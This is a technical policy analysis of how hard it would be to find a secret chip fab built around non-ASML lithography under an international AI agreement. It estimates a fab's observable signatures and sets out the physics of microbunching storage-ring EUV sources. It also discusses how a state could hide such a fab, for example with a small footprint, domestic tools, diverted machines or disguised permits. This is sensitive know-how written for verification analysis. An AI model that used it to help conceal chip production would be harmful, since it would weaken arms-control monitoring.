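# Detectability of chip fabs built around unconventional lithography

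## Why the choice of lithography matters for finding hidden fabs

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on discs of silicon called wafers. The most advanced fabs print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that can do this. Several proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence rely on that bottleneck. Under these proposals, governments would count the specialised chips that AI systems run on, starting at the fabs, so the count would miss chips made in a secret fab. How hard such a fab would be to find depends partly on its printing equipment, which affects whom the state has to buy from, how large the buildings are and how much electricity they use. Chinese groups are working on several ways to print fine patterns without ASML, but verification proposals contain little about what fabs using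 these methods would look like from outside.

### How a fab prints a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above them. The fab builds this stack in hundreds of steps. For a typical layer, machines deposit a thin film across the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive material called resist, project the desired pattern onto the resist with light, and wash away the parts that the light has changed. The remaining resist acts as a stencil. Etching machines cut through its gaps into the film below, other machines strip off the resist, and the process repeats for the next layer.

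Lithography is the step that puts the pattern into the resist. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls, counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7-nanometre logic chip in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. "7-nanometre" is the trade's name for a generation of chips, and no part of the chip need measure exactly that.)

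Each exposure involves a light source, a mask, a scanner and the resist. The mask is a plate that carries the pattern, usually at four times its final size. The scanner contains the optics that shrink the mask's image and project it onto the wafer, and the moving stages that align successive layers to within a few nanometres. In an EUV machine, the source and the scanner are separate pieces of engineering, and most of the alternatives replace only the source. A fab that took its EUV light from an electron accelerator or a new kind of plasma source would still need to obtain mirrors, masks, resist and a scanner. Nanoimprint presses the pattern into a soft film and electron-beam writing draws it directly, so neither uses a projected image.

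The reason for using such short wavelengths is a limit on how fine an image any lens or mirror can form:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here R is half the distance from one printed line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ is lower for better processes but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The older technology, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), uses light of 193 nanometres and a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35. This gives a minimum R of roughly 36 nanometres. Standard EUV scanners have an NA of only 0.33, but their 13.5-nanometre light lowers the minimum to about 10 nanometres.

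Nearly every material, including air and glass, absorbs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres because mirrors with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon reflect well in a narrow band around it, and hot tin emits strongly in the same band. The mirrors still lose about 30 per cent of the light at each bounce. After ten bounces about 3 per cent is left (0.7 to the tenth power), so the source has to be very bright. ASML's source uses a laser to vaporise 50,000 droplets of tin a second. The whole machine contains over 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million, by the American Enterprise Institute's figures, and the Dutch government has barred its export to China since 2019.

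AI chips can be made without EUV. A fab can split a dense pattern into two, three or four sparser ones and print them in turn with immersion DUV, a technique called multi-patterning. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without owning an EUV machine. But multi-patterning is more expensive. The same think tank reports estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than that of TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, and that as few as 20 per cent of the chips work. A government with a secret programme might accept those numbers, though a company with competitors would hesitate.

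### Why an AI agreement would look for undeclared fabs

States that do not trust each other will want to check compliance with any agreement that limits AI development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking the chips, because data centres are too easy to hide. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor, needs about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes. Some 500 data centres worldwide already exceed 10 megawatts, and developers may be able to spread one large training run over many small sites. Fewer than 20 fabs make new cutting-edge chips, so inspectors could register each chip there and follow it to its data centre. This works only if no other fabs are making such chips.

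Failing to find even one small fab could matter a good deal. Suppose the fab starts 2,000 wafers a month, where a large commercial plant might start 50,000. About 60 chips the size of a big AI processor fit on a wafer. If one in five works, the low yield reported for SMIC, the fab would make close to 290,000 working chips a year, nearly a fifth of the 1.6 million that the Chinese technology company Huawei is aiming for in 2026. This rough estimate is based on wafer geometry and one reported yield, and it assumes that the state can get the memory and packaging needed to make the processors usable. Some proposals set limits far below that output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent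 of 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

The most explicit list of ways to find an undeclared fab comes from Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. A state could make chips in secret by under-reporting a declared fab's output, adding undeclared machines to a declared fab, or building a fab it never declares. For finding undeclared fabs, Baker lists national technical means (satellites, intercepted signals and other ways of watching a state without its permission), monitoring of the firms that supply fabs with machines and materials, and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites. The list takes up a few lines in an appendix, and Baker offers it as a demonstration of what is possible, not as a policy. Satellites and challenge inspections are missing from a footnote that lists the layers of the verification system that look at least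 90 per cent likely to catch a violation. That footnote includes instruments on production lines, the search for undeclared machines, spot checks on registered chips and a waiting period before old chips are destroyed.

The evidence that remote sensing can find hidden fabs is especially thin. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says in its summary that remote sensing can detect unauthorised data centres and semiconductor manufacturing by their appearance and heat. But the section explaining the method covers only the signs of a data centre, which it lists as specialised cooling units, deliveries of computing equipment and heat from processors. A fab also gives off heat, but from different equipment, and the paper does not say what would distinguish a fab from any other large plant.

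Finding hidden fabs therefore depends mostly on monitoring suppliers. Scher and Thiergart judge that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that the ability to track EUV machines probably makes it feasible to prevent secret production for years. They say this holds only if no alternative way of making chips becomes viable, which worries them most in a world where highly capable AI does the engineering. They also call their feasibility ratings quick estimates that deserve low confidence. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, a technical body would monitor fabs and their key inputs so that "unmonitored supply chains are not established", and even treaty members would need the consent of the treaty's executive council before passing chipmaking equipment to one another. In support of this approach, Scher and colleagues point out that TSMC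 makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, that two or three companies dominate the fast memory AI processors need, and that only ASML makes EUV machines. They conclude that the chain would be "hard to clandestinely replicate".

Even inspectors inside a fab would rely on recognizing ASML's machines. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an inspector who finds ASML's EUV machines can readily tell what kind of chips the fab could make, and can estimate its maximum output from the number of lithography machines or the floor area.

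### If the machines come from somewhere else

These proposals rely, to different degrees, on the assumption that the important machines come from a few known sellers outside the suspected government's control. A domestic toolmaker is not outside that control. Its domestic sales don't pass through customs, and a verifier who wants to see its orders must get them from a company that answers to the suspected government. Wasil and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem, since their table of evasion techniques lists local chip manufacture as a way around customs monitoring. If the tool is also unconventional, the important machines no longer come from the known sellers. The verifier's watch list may then name the wrong parts, and an inspector may walk past a machine without knowing what it can print.

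Some ways of detecting a fab remain even if it uses an exotic light source, because it still needs etching and deposition tools, clean materials, memory and packaging. A domestic lithography industry is also hard to keep secret because of its size. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) notes that ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, and a Chinese equivalent with even a fraction of that number would employ many people who could talk.

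In conventional lithography, China has by late 2026 produced its first immersion machines, but its most advanced chipmaking still depends on imported ones. The Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor that SMIC makes for Huawei, was the most advanced chip made in China when it launched in late 2025, according to Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*; the research firm SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. In July 2026, Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, was reported to have begun producing immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report based on an unnamed source and on the news site The Information, the machines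 had yet to be delivered and needed more testing. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had already been delivered and were on trial in fabs. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares those five machines a year with 130 from ASML. In November, an older toolmaker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, showed new lithography systems and said that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its wafer-printing machines were domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). An EUV prototype that engineers built secretly in Shenzhen remains years from production. A month before the Aishengna news, Low and colleagues expected China to make immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the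 late 2030s.

A hidden fab, though, does not have to operate at commercial scale. Scher and Thiergart warn against confusing what companies do to save money with what a state could do if it had to. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that one of ASML's immersion machines can make at most 2.4 million wafer passes a year, or 200,000 a month. A 7-nanometre wafer needs more than 80 exposures, and an immersion fab must double or quadruple a dozen or so of them, which brings the total to about 100. The small fab, making 2,000 wafers a month, would therefore need 200,000 passes a month, which one machine could handle if it ran nonstop at full speed. Allowing for downtime and slower running, the fab would need perhaps two or three machines. The large fab would need 25 at full speed and more like 50 in practice. These estimates do not account for the cheaper machines on which a fab would normally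 print simpler layers.

By that estimate, Aishengna's 2026 output could in principle equip a small secret fab. Whether it could in practice depends on factors that no outsider has measured. JP Morgan analysts quoted in The Straits Times stress yield, reliability, throughput and overlay, which is how precisely one exposure aligns with another. Multi-patterning leaves little room for overlay error. SMIC has reportedly tried an immersion machine designed for 28-nanometre chips on 7-nanometre work, but a trial falls well short of steady production.

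A state could also divert ASML machines that it already owns. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese firms bought close to 90 suitable machines in 2024 alone. Two or three could go missing from a fleet of several hundred. But these machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's own staff often provide it on site. The state would have to either maintain a diverted machine without ASML's help or let ASML's staff visit it, which would leave evidence abroad that servicing a Chinese-made machine would not.

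Aishengna's history gives some idea of how visible a domestic supplier is. The company was founded in August 2023 with registered capital of seven billion yuan (about a billion US dollars). It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. Reuters was the first to name it publicly as the maker of the machines, nearly three years after its founding. Corporate and recruitment records then showed that it shared a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up. Foreign intelligence services may well have known much sooner, but the public evidence came from people and paperwork, and none of it came from a foreign equipment seller.

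### Seeing a building and knowing what it is

A hidden fab can go unnoticed, or it can be seen and mistaken for something else. Finding one therefore involves both detection, which is establishing that something is there, and identification, which is establishing what it is. These require different evidence, and a given kind of lithography may make one easier and the other harder. A fab with a large accelerator attached would be difficult to overlook, but an outsider might mistake it for a physics laboratory. A fab full of compact electron-beam writers might go unnoticed.

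The verification literature treats satellites as good at spotting construction but poor at identifying a building's purpose. Scher and Thiergart rate satellite imagery as highly feasible for spotting the construction of fabs and data centres, but add that it may struggle to tell a data centre from other industrial buildings. They also note that instruments that sense underground digging reveal a cavity but not its purpose. Baker found the same problem in nuclear inspections, where a building's size, heat, security and fittings could be consistent with a uranium enrichment plant without proving that it was one. Satellite images were suggestive, but inspectors needed firmer evidence before they could accuse a state of cheating.

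A hidden fab is harder to identify when more innocent sites resemble it. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a country has 300 industrial sites that could pass for a fab, and one of them is the secret fab. Analysts have a test that flags a real hidden fab 90 per cent of the time and an innocent site 5 per cent of the time. They would flag about 15 innocent sites and probably the hidden fab too, so any given flag would have roughly a one in 18 chance of being right. Inspecting all 16 flagged sites might settle the matter, if the treaty allows that many challenge inspections and the host country does not stall.

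A verifier also has to tell a secret fab apart from legitimate ones. China has many legitimate plants that make older chips for cars and appliances, and from the outside a secret line for AI processors could look much like one of them. The quickest way to tell them apart has been to look for ASML's best machines, either on the factory floor or in the company's sales records. If a secret fab doesn't use those machines, the verifier needs some other sign that it can print fine patterns.

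## What a conventional EUV fab shows to an outside observer

The best public description of a modern EUV fab is the *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists the power, water, gas, buildings and staff that TSMC's three-fab plant near Phoenix, Arizona, should need. NIST runs the subsidy programme through which TSMC sought help paying for the fabs' equipment, and US law required an environmental review before the government could provide any money. The figures are fairly credible because TSMC based them on an existing fab in Tainan, which it is copying as closely as it can. A government with a secret fab would not publish such figures, so an outsider would have to estimate each one from a distance.

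### Buildings and construction

TSMC bought 1,129 acres of desert, about 4.6 square kilometres, in December 2020 and started on the first fab the following April. It expected volume production in the first half of 2025, four years later. Work on the second fab began in February 2022, with a target of 2028. A site like this is visible to satellites for years during construction. In the early work outside the fab itself, builders laid three main roads, the city installed water mains and a pumping station, and TSMC dug a concrete flood channel more than 90 metres wide. Sites this large also need many workers. ConstructConnect, a construction news service, reports that the American memory-chip maker Micron expects up to 4,200 workers a day at the busiest stage of building its planned campus in Clay, New York.

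Micron's plans give the best idea of the finished shape. NIST's review of its new fab in Boise, Idaho, describes a four-storey building with a footprint of 1.2 million square feet (about 111,000 square metres, or 16 football pitches). The cleanroom, where the air is filtered and the wafers are processed, takes up about 56,000 square metres. Micron plans fabs of the same size in Clay, each with another 27,000 square metres of cleanroom support space. Sizes vary widely between companies. The Greater Phoenix Economic Council, a local development agency, puts the cleanrooms in TSMC's advanced fabs at about double the area of a standard logic fab.

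EUV also affects the building's height. According to the trade publication eeNews Europe, EUV equipment needs much more space than other equipment, especially overhead, so chipmakers tend to install it in new buildings. A state that wanted to convert an old factory would have fewer to choose from. Height alone is weak evidence of an EUV fab, though, since many warehouses and assembly plants are also tall.

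From above, a big fab looks most like a large data centre. The Federation of American Scientists explains in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that analysts can see a data centre's substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with round fan openings in commercial images with a resolution of 50 centimetres. A big fab has similar equipment, but the Arizona site also has a water treatment centre, a building where tanker lorries unload chemicals, a hazardous-waste building and two plants that supply gases in bulk. An analyst who found all of these around one windowless hall would have good reason to suspect a fab, although a factory making display panels could have much the same facilities.

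Images taken during the first year or two of construction show a large steel or concrete shell that could become almost anything. The outbuildings that help identify a fab come later, and some evidence may never be visible. The Federation of American Scientists notes that data centres in hot, dry countries may have their substations indoors, that power cables may run underground, and that water-cooled chillers usually sit inside buildings. Its method concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no distinctive outline.

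### Electricity and heat

Each of the Arizona fabs should use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day at full output, an average of 119 megawatts, or about as much as 110,000 American homes. Power lines and transformers give an observer a rough upper limit on what a site can draw, but the actual load is harder to determine. Wasil and colleagues, writing about data centres, suggest that a verifier could obtain grid data through espionage or place measuring devices on the grid, then use the energy figures to estimate computing power. They warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

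A fab's power draw can also be converted into wafer output. TSMC used 34.7 kilowatt-hours per mask layer per wafer in 2025, according to *A Practitioner of Green Power*, the environmental chapter of its annual sustainability report. A mask layer is one pass through the printing cycle, so an advanced wafer with around 80 layers takes about 2,800 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, 119 megawatts would support about 31,000 wafers a month.

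TSMC's totals can be used to check this figure. According to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, the company bought about 28,800 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and shipped the equivalent of 15 million standard wafers, which is about 1,900 kilowatt-hours a wafer. A lower figure is expected because TSMC also makes many older chips with fewer layers. Someone who knew that a site was a fab and how much power it drew could probably estimate its output to within a factor of two. Power use alone wouldn't be enough to identify the site as a fab, since data centres, aluminium smelters and chlorine works also draw a lot of power around the clock.

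Almost all the electricity ends up as heat. Each Arizona fab should also burn 14,160 therms of natural gas a day, which adds about 17 megawatts. Much of this heat probably leaves in water vapour. The first fab will take 18 million litres a day from the city and return 14.4 million. If the other 3.6 million litres evaporate, they will carry away roughly 100 megawatts, about three-quarters of the heat from the electricity and gas combined.

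An infrared sensor might detect the cooling towers, especially at night, when the sun is not heating the ground around them. But Wasil and colleagues note that an operator could release the heat into a large body of water instead. Even a clear heat reading would only confirm that the site uses a lot of energy.

### Water, gases and chemicals

Fabs repeatedly rinse wafers with ultrapure water, from which they have removed nearly every particle, mineral and dissolved gas. TSMC used an average of 153 litres of tap water per mask layer in 2025, or about 12,000 litres for an 80-layer wafer. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, estimates that a single large fab can use up to 38 million litres a day, far more than the first Arizona building and more than many data centres. In one of Taiwan's science parks, TSMC uses nearly 15 per cent of the region's water supply. A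 water company would know about such a customer, and a foreign agency might learn of it from the company's records or from the new mains. But paper mills and power stations also use large volumes of water, so high water use alone is weak evidence of a fab.

The waste water's composition is more distinctive. The Arizona plant will have separate treatment lines for acids, ammonia, fluoride and tetramethylammonium hydroxide, the liquid that develops exposed resist. Few industries discharge this combination, although display factories do. An investigator would need samples from a sewer, a river or the soil, and the fab's recycling could leave little to sample. TSMC must have a second treatment plant running in Arizona by mid-2028, which should let it reuse at least 95 per cent of its water.

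Large fabs also need a steady supply of nitrogen and other gases. Two suppliers are building bulk gas plants at the western end of the Arizona site. Plants that separate gases from air usually have tall, insulated columns, which show up well in satellite images. Such plants also stand beside steelworks, refineries and chemical plants, so an analyst would have to work out what the neighbouring building uses the gas for. A small fab could have its gas delivered by tanker and have no gas plant of its own.

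The exhaust contains some of the most specific evidence of a fab, but only in small amounts. Fabs use fluorinated gases such as carbon tetrafluoride and nitrogen trifluoride to etch films and clean the chambers of their machines. These gases warm the climate thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide, so TSMC destroys them in treatment units connected to the machines. Some of these units run at 700 to 1,000 degrees Celsius. TSMC reports removing 96 per cent of the gases. Those that escape make up about a tenth of its direct and electricity-related emissions, or 1.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

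The mass of gas a sensor would have to detect is small. Divided among 15 million wafers, the total comes to 92 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per wafer, the same warming effect as about 12 grams of carbon tetrafluoride. By that measure, a fab making 2,000 wafers a month would release around 300 kilograms of gas a year, and one making 50,000 would release about 7 tonnes. Without treatment, each would release about 25 times as much. Aluminium smelters also release carbon tetrafluoride, in much greater quantities. It would be hard to distinguish a treated fab's emissions from theirs at a monitoring station hundreds of kilometres away, but it might be possible with an instrument just downwind of the fab.

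A fab also needs a supply of chemicals. NIST lists acids and bases, solvents, metal compounds, and specialty gases that deposit materials such as tungsten or add arsenic to the silicon. Many of these arrive by lorry, but a lorry seen from above could be serving a drug factory or a solar-cell plant. Suppliers' sales records are more useful, because a fab can't easily switch to an ordinary industrial grade. TSMC's specifications are so tight that it tries to use the same material suppliers in Arizona as in Tainan, and it expects to import what it cannot buy locally. Customs data could reveal a new buyer of imported resist or etching gas, but materials and lithography machines bought from domestic firms would not appear in that data.

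### People and paperwork

NIST's environmental review puts the operating staff of TSMC's three Arizona fabs at 3,250, while a later NIST summary of the award gives more than 6,000 direct manufacturing jobs. These figures imply about 1,100 to 2,000 people per fab. A fab running below capacity does not need proportionally fewer staff. NIST estimated that, without the subsidy, TSMC would run a single fab at 50 to 70 per cent of its capacity with 1,150 workers. That is slightly more than the per-fab average in the environmental review, partly because three fabs on one site can share staff.

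A fab's staff leave traces that outsiders can observe. TSMC has put solar panels above some 4,000 parking spaces in Arizona, and any commercial satellite can image them. Shift changes create traffic, and recruiters look for people with unusual experience, such as engineers who have run etching machines. But a car park reveals little about what its users do, and a legitimate chipmaker might also advertise for an etching engineer. Someone who has worked inside can confirm what the site does. Wasil and colleagues propose legal protection, secure reporting channels and payments for whistleblowers, whom they expect to find among contractors and local residents as well as employees. They note that a government could respond by keeping the organisation small and strictly secret.

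The Arizona plant needs more than 600 permits, covering matters from its structure to its hazardous materials. In an open country, such permits would be among the easiest evidence to find. A government running a secret programme could exempt the fab from ordinary permits or file them under another purpose, so the absence of a public permit would not indicate whether the fab existed.

### How much of this comes from lithography

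One EUV machine uses about 1.2 megawatts at full speed. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives a measured 5.5 kilowatt-hours per wafer pass for the NXE:3800E in 2025. ASML executive Teun van Gogh, quoted in Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind*, says customers can process about 220 wafers an hour. Multiplying the two gives 1.21 megawatts. *Shining brighter* (van Gerven, 2025) cites a similar estimate from the consultancy TechInsights, a maximum of 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year, which averages 1.16 megawatts. Most of this power goes into making the light, because a plasma source turns very little of its electricity into usable EUV.

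TechInsights' *EUV Lithography* attributes only about 11 per cent of the electricity in leading-edge fabs to EUV tools, although each tool needs over a megawatt. The share may be lower for a less advanced process. A wafer with 14 EUV layers would use 77 kilowatt-hours in the scanners at ASML's rate, less than 3 per cent of the 2,800 it needs in total. Real scanners also draw power while waiting or running slowly, which might double the share to 6 per cent. A process with 25 EUV layers would bring it to around 10 per cent, close to TechInsights' figure.

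The older lithography machines add little to electricity use. The *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, a tool from the German technology think tank interface, estimates that EUV takes roughly ten times as much electricity as 193-nanometre immersion. If so, the other 66 exposures on an 80-layer wafer would use about 36 kilowatt-hours, just over 1 per cent of the total. These figures leave out some of the cooling, vacuum and clean air around the machines. TechInsights' *Breaking Down the Environment 'Budgets' of Chipmaking* (2025) says that a cluster of EUV scanners with its support systems can draw tens of megawatts.

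Lithography also takes up a small share of a fab's floor space. A rough allowance is 200 square metres of cleanroom for each EUV scanner, including access for repairs and the adjoining machine that coats and develops the resist, and 100 for each older scanner. A fab making 50,000 wafers a month would have about ten EUV scanners and 33 older ones, so lithography would occupy about 5,000 square metres. That is a tenth of a cleanroom the size of Micron's, and the EUV scanners alone would take less than 4 per cent. Even if the allowances were doubled, lithography would take only about a fifth of the floor.

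That other work, from etching to inspection, is much the same whatever prints the pattern, and so are the chemicals, exhaust treatment and water plants it needs. According to interface, wafer-processing tools of all kinds account for around 56 per cent of a fab's energy, and the rest goes to ventilation, chillers, pumps and other services. An older study by EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that process tools used just over 40 per cent, followed by chillers and recirculating air. Replacing a fab's EUV scanners with something that used no electricity would cut its total load by perhaps a tenth at most.

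The choice of lithography can change how much other equipment a fab needs. SemiAnalysis reports that in Intel's comparison of two ways to make one metal layer with EUV, a single exposure on ASML's newest, higher-NA type of machine replaced three exposures on the standard type and a sequence of more than 40 process steps. A fab using an alternative with poor resolution would have to rely on multi-patterning, which requires more etching and deposition machines, more floor space and more chemicals for the same number of chips. A new light source could therefore make a fab easier to spot even if the source itself were small.

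### The two reference fabs

A fab becomes important to an AI agreement at a much smaller size than the Arizona plant. Consider one that makes a million large AI chips a year. The number of whole rectangular chips that fit on a round wafer is approximately

N ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one chip. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a chip, and the second takes off the incomplete chips around the edge. Standard wafers are 300 millimetres across. A standard scanner can print a chip of up to 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure. These values give about 60 chips per wafer.

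Suppose that 45 of the 60 chips on each wafer work, a yield of 75 per cent. A million working chips a year would then take about 22,000 wafers, or nearly 2,000 a month. If each wafer needs 14 EUV layers, the fab has to perform 311,000 wafer exposures a year, an average of 35 an hour. ASML's current machine can do 220 an hour, so a single one would be idle most of the time. Four scanners that each managed only ten an hour would also be enough.

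The yield of 75 per cent is somewhat optimistic. In a simple model where defects are scattered randomly, the share of perfect chips is e^(−SD), where S is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. With one defect in every ten square centimetres, a good rate for an advanced process, only 42 per cent of chips this large would be perfect, or 25 per wafer. Chipmakers recover many of the others by switching off damaged sections and selling the chips with slightly less computing power, so a fab might reach 45 usable chips per wafer. A new secret fab could do much worse. At the 20 per cent yield reported for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, it would get only 12 per wafer.

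Fourteen EUV layers is also an assumption, reasonable for a 5-nanometre-class process, but chipmakers seldom publish the number. A process that used EUV only for its most difficult layers might need five, and a more advanced one could need 25. The table gives the average number of exposures per hour for a million chips a year if the fab never stops.

| Good chips per wafer | Wafers a month | 5 EUV layers | 14 EUV layers | 25 EUV layers |
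|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1,900 | 13 | 35 | 63 |
| 25 | 3,300 | 23 | 64 | 114 |
| 12 | 6,900 | 48 | 133 | 238 |

One ASML machine running at half its rated speed could handle six of these nine cases, and three such machines could handle all nine. A state with low yield can still make a million chips, but it needs a larger fab. If the fab stays at 2,000 wafers a month, getting only 12 working chips per wafer rather than 45 cuts its output by almost three-quarters.

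At 50,000 wafers a month, the same 14 layers require about 960 exposures an hour. Between four and five scanners could manage this if they ran nonstop at 220 an hour. With repairs, waiting time and layers that need a longer exposure, each might average 100 to 120, so the fab would need eight to ten. Van Gogh expects the rated speed to reach about 330 an hour by the end of the decade, which would cut the number to around six. The small fab depends less on fast, reliable machines than a commercial one does, so a light source too weak for TSMC could still be good enough for a secret programme.

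Electricity use falls less steeply with output than the number of exposures does. At 2,800 kilowatt-hours a wafer, the large fab would draw about 190 megawatts and the small one 7.6. A realistic load for the small fab is perhaps 10 to 20 megawatts, because it still has to filter its air all day and own at least one of every essential machine, most of them partly idle. TSMC's 2025 water figures give some idea of this overhead. Several new fabs that were still preparing for production accounted for about 20 per cent of its tap water use, and leaving them out would lower its average use per mask layer from 153 litres to 122.

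The same reasoning applies to floor space. Judging by Micron's cleanrooms, the large fab would need 40,000 to 60,000 square metres, although memory and logic fabs differ. One twenty-fifth of that is about 2,000 square metres, which is too little for a full set of machines plus spares for the ones that break most often. Roughly 4,000 to 8,000 square metres seems more plausible. The table below combines these estimates and assumes that each building's footprint is twice its cleanroom area, as in Micron's plans. Staff numbers for the large fab are scaled up from the two Arizona figures, and those for the small fab are little more than a guess.

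| | Small fab | Large fab |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| EUV exposures an hour, 14 layers | 35–40 | 960 |
| ASML EUV scanners | 1, or 2 with a spare | 8–10 |
| Average electricity use | 10–20 MW | about 190 MW |
| Tap water a day | 1–2 million litres | about 20 million litres |
| Cleanroom | 4,000–8,000 m² | 40,000–60,000 m² |
| Building footprint | 8,000–16,000 m² | 80,000–120,000 m² |
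| Operating staff | 300–600 | 1,700–3,200 |

The large fab would be hard to miss, though analysts might at first mistake it for a data centre or a display factory. The small one would cover one or two football pitches and use less power than the sites for which the Federation of American Scientists designed its method. Scher and Thiergart count some 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, which suggests how many innocent sites have a similar load, even without including ordinary factories. A verifier would probably need evidence from suppliers, staff or waste, as well as images, to identify the small fab.

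The light source also has a larger effect on what an observer sees at the small fab. A source that needed 10 megawatts would add about 5 per cent to the large fab's load, which could pass for normal variation between plants. It would add 50 to 100 per cent to the small fab's load.

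## How a steady-state microbunching storage ring would make EUV light

One Chinese alternative to ASML's tin-plasma source is an electron storage ring, an accelerator in which electrons circle for hours and give off light when magnets bend their path. Storage rings already make EUV light for research, but far too little to print chips in quantity. In 2010 Daniel Ratner, a doctoral student at Stanford University, and his adviser, the accelerator physicist Alexander Chao, proposed steady-state microbunching (SSMB), which would make the electrons radiate in step and could raise the output thousands of times. Since 2017 a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing has been designing a ring that would supply about a kilowatt of EUV light to each scanner.

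### How electrons in a ring make light

Electrons in a storage ring travel through a vacuum pipe at almost the speed of light, and magnets steer them round a closed loop. They lose energy as synchrotron light each time a magnet turns them. The lost energy is restored by a radio-frequency cavity, a metal chamber with a rapidly oscillating electric field. Only electrons that arrive at the right moment get the right push, so the cavity also gathers them into bunches. These are typically about a centimetre long and 60 centimetres apart, according to a 2024 press release from Adlershof, the Berlin science park that houses the ring used for the SSMB experiments.

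An ordinary bending magnet spreads its light over a wide range of wavelengths. An undulator, a row of magnets whose fields point alternately up and down, makes the electrons wiggle and concentrates the light around one wavelength:

λ = (1 + K²/2) × λᵤ / (2γ²)

Here λᵤ is the undulator's period, the distance over which its field repeats. K measures how strongly the magnets bend the beam, and γ is the electron's energy divided by its energy at rest, 0.511 MeV (million electronvolts). The factor 2γ² turns a period of centimetres into a wavelength of nanometres. One γ comes from relativity, which shortens the undulator in the electron's frame of reference, and the remaining 2γ comes from the Doppler effect, which compresses the waves the electron emits forward.

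The Tsinghua doctoral thesis *Theoretical and Experimental Studies on Steady-state Microbunching* (Deng, 2022) uses an energy of 400 MeV, a period of 1 centimetre and a K of 1.14. That makes γ about 783, and the formula gives 1.65 × 1 cm / (2 × 783²), or 13.5 nanometres. For an accelerator, 400 MeV is modest, since large X-ray rings run at several thousand MeV.

Getting the right wavelength is therefore fairly easy. *Recent progress on a Steady-State MicroBunching light source at Tsinghua University* (Li, 2022) recounts that researchers began trying lithography with synchrotron light in the 1980s. Getting enough power is much harder. A beam of 1 ampere is a high current for a storage ring. By the standard formulas, such a beam passing through an undulator with 79 of Deng's 1-centimetre periods would radiate about 120 watts in all directions and at all wavelengths. Only a watt or two would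 fall within the 2 per cent band around 13.5 nanometres that a scanner's mirrors reflect, whereas ASML's current source supplies about 600 watts. Closing the gap would take hundreds of undulators.

### Why electrons in step give so much more

The electrons in a centimetre-long bunch are scattered over about 700,000 wavelengths of EUV light. Their waves reach any given point with random timing and mostly cancel, so the total power is only N times that of one electron, where N is the number of electrons. If all N sat within a small fraction of a wavelength, the crests would coincide and the combined wave would be N times as high. Power is proportional to the square of a wave's height, so the output would be N² times that of one electron. In *Storage Ring Based Steady State Microbunching*, Chao starts from the premise that electrons radiate more readily than anything else, so the remaining question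 is how to arrange them to radiate efficiently.

Real bunches fall between these two extremes. For a bunch of N electrons the power is

P = P₁ × [N + N(N − 1)b²]

where P₁ is the power from one electron and b, the bunching factor, runs from 0 for electrons at random to 1 for electrons all at the same point. If the electrons follow a bell curve along the beam with standard deviation σ, then

b = exp(−(2πσ/λ)²/2)

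For 13.5-nanometre light, b is about 0.38 for a 3-nanometre bunch and about 0.07 for a 5-nanometre bunch. Power depends on b², so the longer bunch emits about thirty times less power. The table ignores the beam's width and applies both formulas to a microbunch of 22,000 electrons, the number Deng gives for a 1-ampere beam with one microbunch every 1,064 nanometres.

| Bunch length σ | Bunching factor b | EUV power compared with the same electrons at random |
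|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 0.65 | 9,200 times |
| 3 nm | 0.38 | 3,100 times |
| 5 nm | 0.07 | 100 times |
| 7 nm | 0.005 | 1.5 times |
| 10 nm | 0.00002 | no gain |

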